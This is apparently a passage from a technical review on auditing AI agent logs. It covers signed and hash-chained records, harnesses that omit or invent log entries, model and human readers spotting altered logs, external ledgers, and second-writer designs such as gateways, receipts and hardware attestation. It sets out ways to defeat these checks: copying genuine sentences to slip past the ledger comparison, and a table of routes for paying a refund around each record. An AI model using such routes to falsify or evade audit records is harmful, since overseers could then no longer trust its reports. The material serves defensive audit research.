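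Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system adds about 48 microseconds per event, but that is the total recording time. The increase over a plain log is about 27 microseconds. Even the total is a tiny fraction of the time a call to a payment service takes. The 48-microsecond figure is a median, so it doesn't reflect the tens of milliseconds the system takes to prepare a blockchain transaction after every hundredth event.

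Posting a hash after every 100 events would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine measurements from a test network with assumed prices. If the agent produces one event per second, an operator would have up to 100 seconds to rewrite an event before the next hash is posted. Posting after every ten events would cut this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

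The messaging verifier is slow mainly because it checks the entire checkpoint log. Without that check, the median time falls from 930 to 352 milliseconds. The log has 1,200 records with two signatures each, and the verifier reads it twice, once for the claim and once for the earlier result, so each claim requires 4,800 signature checks. Measured separately, checking the log took 583 milliseconds. This time grows almost in proportion to the log's length, so a million records would take about eight minutes per claim. An auditor with many claims could avoid most of this work by checking the shared log once and reusing the result.

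Small differences in these measurements may be due to chance. In Liu and Yu's trial with a live language model, tasks averaged 771 milliseconds without signed evidence, 826 with the simplest format and 813 with co-signing. Co-signing requires more work than the simplest format, so its lower average probably reflects variation in the model's speed over only 30 tasks per format.

### Why a perfect score is weak evidence

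Someone without K has about one chance in 2^256 of guessing a correct HMAC. Neither 500 trials nor 500 million would be enough to measure a probability that small. These trials can find programming errors, such as a missing check or one whose result the program ignores.

Repeating a test does little to find skipped checks, because a verifier that skips a check usually does so every time. Fernandez's 500 trials on the log are therefore closer to five tests than to 500. Liu and Yu calculate that no acceptances in 1,000 trials puts the true acceptance rate below 0.38%, with 95% confidence. That calculation suits random failures, but a forger looks for an alteration that always works. Liu and Yu acknowledge this and describe their result as a check of the implementation, not a measure of security.

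In all five studies, the developers tested verifiers they had written themselves. A developer who forgets to protect a field will probably also forget to alter it in a test. The hashes in Stone's AIVS format leave out a tool's outputs, so a test that altered only the hashed fields would show perfect detection. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that no independent verifier has yet checked NovaFabric's exports.

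In earlier work, Liu and Yu tried a less predictable method, having language models devise the attacks. They no longer count the results as evidence because they later changed the record format and the saved files lack the prompts or other details needed to interpret the results. The experiment is worth repeating on the current version, since a model that hasn't seen the developer's list of attacks might try one that isn't on it.

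### A more informative test

A better method is to run several independently written verifiers on one shared set of files, called test vectors, as Chalkias and colleagues did with Ed25519 libraries. For agent logs, the set would need:

- genuine exports that every verifier must accept
- forgeries by an editor, by an administrator who rebuilds the whole log, and by someone with the signing key
- genuine evidence from the wrong case, log or date
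- the expected verdict and reason for each file, fixed before anyone runs a verifier
- the private test keys, so that other people can add forgeries of their own

Some test files should come in pairs. For example, if the operator rewrites a log and signs it with the real key, a verifier should accept the log on its own but reject it when also given an earlier checkpoint from a witness. The pair shows whether the verifier uses outside evidence correctly, and few of the published trials included such a test.

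Developers can test the test set by disabling one check in a verifier, running all the files again, and seeing whether any verdict changes. If none does, the set has a gap. This would have been a good way to find the ignored check in Sigstore's Ruby library.

The main obstacle is that the five systems use different formats, so their verifiers can't read one another's files. As a first step, every revision of the IETF drafts could come with test vectors, and someone independent could write a second verifier, as Msebenzi did for Farley's draft.

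## Signed records that are false or incomplete

Even if the refund export passes every check, with the right key and a faultless verifier, the harness could have written "approves" in r2 when the reviewer refused the refund. It could also have paid a second refund without recording it.

Zhao cites the financial auditing standard ISA 315, which distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events really happened) from completeness (the records leave nothing out). A signature establishes only integrity, which means that the records have not changed since someone signed them.

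### A harness that writes false records

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a harness for coding agents, and then made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

This had to happen, because the program hashes a false record exactly as it hashes a true one. The experiment used a hash chain without a signature, but the result carries over to signatures. Every signature scheme has to satisfy this condition:

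```
Verify(public key, m, Sign(private key, m)) = valid    for every message m
```

Here m can be any sequence of bytes. The head of a false log is 256 bits like any other head, so signing it gives a valid signature. The signing program could refuse a false record only if it could check the record against a source of information other than the harness.

The frameworks that operators use rarely supply such a source. Of the sixteen that Dai and colleagues audited, none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log that the framework itself writes, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen keep no such log. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code, and it quoted a file and line for each. A second model, from another vendor, gave the same result for fifteen frameworks and gave the sixteenth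 partial credit. Human annotators checked a sample of the audit's other findings, but not this one.

### Gaps that nobody intended

Logs also lose records without anyone tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If a model sends more than one call in a reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the refusal. The log also omits both when SWE-agent rejects one of a call's arguments. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released, with GPT-5.5, and found tool calls missing from the logs of 19 out of 28 runs, though each log read as complete and orderly.

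SWE-agent rejected these calls, so the gaps didn't hide any effect on the outside world. The gaps would still mislead an investigator who wanted to know which calls a model had issued. Suppose one model reply contained calls to pay a refund and to delete the reviewer's decision. If the harness rejected both calls in this way, the log would contain no trace of them, and its signature would still be valid.

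Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with a record kept outside the harness and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader could not tell from a log alone whether it was one of the 33.

### Whether a careful reader would notice

An auditor also reads the log, and might notice a false record because it contradicts the records around it. To measure how often readers notice, Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs and removed, rewrote or added one item in each copy. Three language models read the originals and the altered copies in separate sessions. Twenty people did the same, with three assigned to each original or altered log, and the majority judgment was used.

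| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five clean logs. Cruder alterations would be easier to catch than these. Dai and colleagues revised their alteration program five times, until a strong model that saw both copies of a log side by side could pick out the altered one no more often than chance.

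Given the log, the models identified the fault the coding agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less given only the finished code. They were much worse at judging whether a log was faithful. When asked directly, Claude labeled 7 of the 14 aider logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek labeled 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 faithful ones, so its answers were no help in telling them apart.

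The invented sentence was easier to find, but Claude flagged it only when asked whether the log was faithful. It did so in all 14 logs. When asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report in all 14.

Dai and colleagues also had the models quote the passages behind each answer and label which ones rested on more than the agent's own words. The models overstated the share that did by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. An auditor can use a model to find where to look in a long log, but shouldn't rely on it to judge how well supported an answer is.

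### A ledger kept outside the harness

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a second writer, which is separate from the harness and keeps its own record of the same actions. Their second writer is a pair of logging programs. One sits between the harness and the model and copies every request and reply. The other logs each process that starts and each file that changes on the machine. Together they write a ledger that the harness can't alter.

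A comparison program then checks the ledger against the harness's log. Items found only in the ledger are omissions from the log, while items found only in the log are ones the harness added or rewrote. Harnesses legitimately write some text of their own, such as error messages, so each log format needs a short list of exemptions.

| Logs tested | Alterations found | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
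| aider, made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 |

The middle row is the best evidence, because Dai and colleagues committed to every rule and exemption before the logs existed. The comparison reported missing items in 15 of those 84 logs, but SWE-agent had really dropped those calls. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, Dai and colleagues also compared clean logs with the ledger of a different run, and the program flagged every log.

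Dai and colleagues counted the 37 false alarms in the last row using exemptions they had named beforehand. Most occurred because a harness doesn't send the final tool output of a run back to the model, so that output never appears in the copied traffic. With exemptions they wrote after reading the logs, the number fell to one.

In another test, a language model that had been given the rules, the exemptions and the ledger tried to insert inventions that the program would miss. It failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text. It succeeded in all 35 attempts when it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, because the program checked only that the sentence had occurred at some point. A revised version, which lets each item in the ledger match only once, caught all 50 attempts in a second round but raised two false alarms on 21 clean logs from one harness.

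A record of model traffic would not reveal a false log entry if the harness gave the model the same false information. Dai and colleagues also built this case, using a program that changed failing test results to passing ones before either the model or the log received them, so the copied traffic contained the false results. But the other logging program had recorded the exit code, a number that a process returns to signal success or failure, and this revealed the falsification in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change.

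#### What the ledger assumes

The study covers five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, so it gives no detection rate for a payments agent that runs for months. The machine's log records exit codes but not output, so both programs can miss a harness that rewrites the text of its final tool output.

For an outside auditor, the most important assumption is that the operator is honest. The ledger is meant to catch a faulty or dishonest harness, but the operator runs the ledger and could rewrite it and the log together to hide something. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, which the operator can't change. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte.

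An auditor could ask the provider for such copies, if it still has them. They would contain the model's request to pay the refund, but they would contain the reviewer's refusal only if the harness had passed it on to the model. If the harness misreported the refusal from the start, the provider's copies would contain the same false version.

### Why a log cannot prove its own completeness

Zhao proves that an auditor without an independent record can't confirm claims of the form "every action met the policy", however well the operator protects its log. Before reading any records, the auditor and the operator fix the policy, the period, the records, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be SUPPORTED, CONTRADICTED or UNDECIDABLE.

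The proof uses a model in which the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. This party may omit actions but never records one it didn't take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records everything that passes through it. A world is one possible history of the period, including all the records. A decision rule is sound if it returns SUPPORTED only in worlds where the claim is true and CONTRADICTED only in worlds where the claim is false.

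**The same-records lemma.** Suppose the rule reads the same records in two worlds, w1 and w2, and the claim is true in w1 but false in w2. Then a sound rule returns UNDECIDABLE in both:

```
records(w1) = records(w2),  so  verdict(w1) = verdict(w2)
claim true in w1:    CONTRADICTED would be wrong there
claim false in w2:   SUPPORTED would be wrong there
```

**The coverage corollary.** Suppose that in every world, the agent could have taken one more action that broke the policy without changing the independent records. Then a sound rule never returns SUPPORTED. If the claim is false, SUPPORTED would be wrong. If the claim is true, the agent could have taken such an action and the audited party could have left it out of its log. The claim would then be false, but the rule's input would be the same, so by the lemma the rule must return UNDECIDABLE.

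The corollary always applies when the auditor has only the operator's log, because the auditor then has no independent records that the extra action could change. For example, suppose the claim is that a reviewer approved every refund the agent paid in April, and the log lists 50 refunds, each with an approval. Those could be all the refunds, or the agent could have paid a 51st that no reviewer had seen and the harness didn't record. The log would contain the same records in either case, so its head, record count and signature would also be the same.

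A checkpoint held by a witness is also the same, since the 51st refund was never in the log. Zhao states in a separate corollary that signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the submitted entries can't justify SUPPORTED.

The model makes an assumption that favors the operator: a harness can omit entries but not invent them. Aider's false sentence shows that a harness can also invent them. If the records couldn't support a claim under this assumption, they still can't without it, because dropping it adds more possible worlds in which the claim is false.

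#### Refuting a claim takes less evidence

A single action can refute a claim about every action. In Zhao's example, a firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The person must approve it through a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent's log and the mail gateway both show an email to a press address on 6 March. The authorization server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant for that email. The firm's claim about March is therefore false, even if every other record from that month is missing.

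This works only if the server's log is complete. In another of Zhao's examples, the server's log for one hour disappeared during a storage migration. An email from that hour has no grant in any surviving record, but the grant may have existed, so the verdict on that email is UNDECIDABLE.

Supporting the same claim is much harder, because the auditor needs a record that would have shown any offending email and must match every delivery in it to a grant.

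#### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

Zhao's last example compares a signed log with an independent record. The agent's log is hash-chained and signed, and it verifies. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The server has no grant for the fourth.

The operator may have hidden the fourth email, but the agent may also have sent it by a route that the harness doesn't log, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Zhao leaves the email UNDECIDABLE until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected to it, shows who sent it. A second writer therefore has to record who acted as well as what happened.

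Without the gateway, the auditor would have had only three records and a valid signature, and would have had no reason to investigate further. Zhao made up the example for teaching and ran no agent, so it can't show how often logs differ from what gateways record.

### Ways to bring in a second writer

The designs below differ in who keeps the other record and in how much of the agent's work it covers.

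#### A gateway log

Zhao advises operators to route important actions through a component that the agent doesn't control, and to check the component's log and the agent's log for entries in either that are missing from the other. For refunds, the payment company's statement already serves as such an independent log. It lists every refund the company paid, and the auditor can ask the company directly for a copy.

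In the email example, the gateway belongs to the same firm as the agent, and the firm's IT staff export the gateway's log. The log is independent of the team that runs the agent, but not of the firm. If the auditor's dispute is with the firm, she should prefer a record from another company.

A gateway also can't record actions that bypass it. Khare, who develops a tracing tool called AgentTrace, warns that a process monitor can't stop an action outside the process it owns. To prevent such bypasses, Dai and colleagues confined each GPT-5.5 run to a network whose only exit was their logging program. They tested the confinement, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. An auditor can ask an operator for similar test results.

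#### Receipts from the service that the agent called

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt for the call with the service's own key. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, a receipt contains the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The owner finds the receipts by searching for a hash of the token that authorised the agent. Neither the agent nor the company that runs it has the services' keys, so neither can forge a receipt. Making a receipt on a laptop took about 0.45 milliseconds, not counting network time, and its signed envelope was 467 bytes.

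A receipt from the payment service would show that a log had left out r3. Showing that the reviewer had refused would require a receipt from the review system too.

Figuera acknowledges that a service can sign a false receipt, or sign an old event again as if it were new. The public log might also return only ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten would pass their checks. The owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log, or by having services submit receipts to several logs. The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part, and Figuera put adoption at zero in 2026.

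Sello protects an owner against whoever runs the agent. If the shop is both the owner and the operator, only the shop can decrypt the receipts. But the token's hash isn't encrypted, so an auditor who has the token can at least count the receipts she finds and ask the shop to decrypt each one.

#### Evidence marked by its origin

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that send one another messages such as "the tests passed" or "a person approved this refund". A service outside the agent's control, called the signer, records the agent's tool calls in a Merkle log. It marks each result T1 if the agent's own process reported it, or T2 if a separate program ran the call and reported the result. The receiver gets the relevant records with the message and judges each claim as proven, unproven or failed. It never judges a claim proven if the claim rests only on T1 records.

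The same marks would help an auditor of the refund log, where r3 would be T1 if the harness reported the payment and T2 if a separate payments program did. Ghosh also ties each human approval to the exact call the person approved, because agents label their own calls. A person who approved a call labelled "refund-81-approved" may only have given permission to read a file.

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. The receiver accepted 10 of the lies, all about facts that had been true earlier, such as tests that had passed until someone changed the code. With plain Agent2Agent, a common protocol that carries no such evidence, the receiver accepted all 712. Ghosh wrote both the protocol and the benchmark, so the 1.4% error rate may not hold for lies that someone else devises.

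The records are reliable only if whoever controls the signer is honest. That party can mark a T1 result as T2 or leave out a call, and nothing in the protocol prevents the shop from running its own signer. Ghosh also excludes proof of absence from the protocol's aims, because the sender chooses which records to disclose. The disclosed records can therefore show that an approval happened, but not that no refusal followed.

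#### A list fixed in advance

An auditor needs to know which records should exist to notice that one is missing. *CLAIMRECEIPT* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) applies this to agent evaluations, where a company might want to hide bad results. Before the runs begin, the company signs a list of every planned run, and each run gets a numbered ticket signed with a separate key. Every run must then end in a signed receipt.

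Zhu and Chang tried this on 30 simulated hotel sales. When they withheld the last receipt, the other 29 still formed a valid chain, but the verifier returned `INCONCLUSIVE_COVERAGE` because one planned run had no result. When they instead withheld the private data behind the receipts, the verifier confirmed that all 30 receipts were present but did not confirm the profits calculated from them.

A refund agent has no list of next month's requests. The shop could have another company number each request before the agent handles it, and the auditor could then look for numbers without an outcome. This wouldn't reveal a refund that the agent paid without a request. Zhu and Chang acknowledge the same limit in their system, which can't detect a transaction that never reaches the ticket stage. They also note that one operator held all the keys in their trial, so the separation between the roles was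 only technical.

#### Records signed by hardware

Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot access. This area can sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software inside it. *TRACE* is a specification for agent records built on attestations. The Linux Foundation (2026) took it over in August from the company OPAQUE, which had developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. A record identifies the software and the policy in force. For tool calls, it contains only their number and a hash of their transcript, so an auditor needs the transcript to learn what the agent did.

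*cMCP*, the reference implementation, is a gateway that runs inside the protected area. The agent sends its tool calls to the gateway, which checks each one against the policy, adds it to a hash chain and signs the result with a key that never leaves the hardware. This protects better than the other designs against an operator that alters its own log and re-signs it, because the operator no longer has the key.

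In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026) of OPAQUE explains that a TRACE record covers only what happens at the gateway: which tools the agent called through it and what the policy decided. The record doesn't yet cover the tool's own response, and it can't show that the policy was a good one. This is a narrower claim than the one OPAQUE's chief executive made to Infosecurity Magazine, that with TRACE, companies can "prove what they actually did" with their agents.

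The hardware can also be attacked. Siddique cites TEE.fail, a project that extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a shop that owns its servers already has. A shop that rents them would need the cloud company's help.

An auditor should also check cMCP's settings. In "advisory" mode, cMCP logs a forbidden call but lets it proceed, and in "silent" mode it neither blocks nor logs the call. For testing, cMCP can run without special hardware, but its signature then provides no more assurance than an ordinary software signature.

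#### How each one fails

Suppose the shop wants to hide a refund from the auditor. For each second writer, the table shows whose help would be enough to falsify its record, and how the refund could be paid without that writer recording it.

| Second writer | Whose help the shop needs | How the payment could go around it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway or payment company's log | Whoever runs the gateway | The agent pays through another bank or account |
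| Signed receipts (Figuera) | The payment service | The agent uses a service that issues no receipts |
| Origin-marked evidence (Ghosh) | Whoever runs the signer; nobody, if the shop does | The agent makes the call without involving the signer |
| List fixed in advance (Zhu and Chang) | Whoever issues the tickets | The agent pays a refund that has no ticket |
| Hardware-signed gateway (TRACE) | Someone with physical access to the machine | The agent calls the payment tool directly |

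Several unrelated second writers make collusion harder. If the payment company, the customer's bank and the review system each keep a record, the shop has to persuade all three. Figuera's protocol relies on this, since it assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest. Bypassing is easier for a dishonest shop because it needs nobody's cooperation. The auditor should therefore start from effects she can observe, such as money leaving the shop's accounts, and work back to the log.

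### Whether signatures are still worth checking

An auditor should still check a log's signature, even though a signed log can be false and the evidence against it comes from somebody else's record, mainly because that other record contains so little. The payment company has the amount, the recipient and the time, but it doesn't know that a reviewer refused the refund or why the agent paid anyway. For that the auditor depends on the shop's log, and she needs the signature to rule out an edit on the way to her.

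A signature also makes the log usable as evidence against the operator. In Zhao's example of the email to the press, the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. In the example with four emails, the firm has signed a log that lists only three. If the auditor's copy were unsigned, the firm could say that somebody had shortened it.

The second writer's records need the same protection, because someone can edit the payment company's statement as easily as the shop's log. Receipts, origin marks, tickets and hardware attestations are signed statements, so the auditor has to check their signatures and keys too.

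Signing records promptly and using outside checkpoints also force a dishonest operator to lie before it knows which refund will be disputed. The shop would need a harness that routinely records refusals as approvals, and each false approval would give the reviewer another chance to notice a decision she never made.
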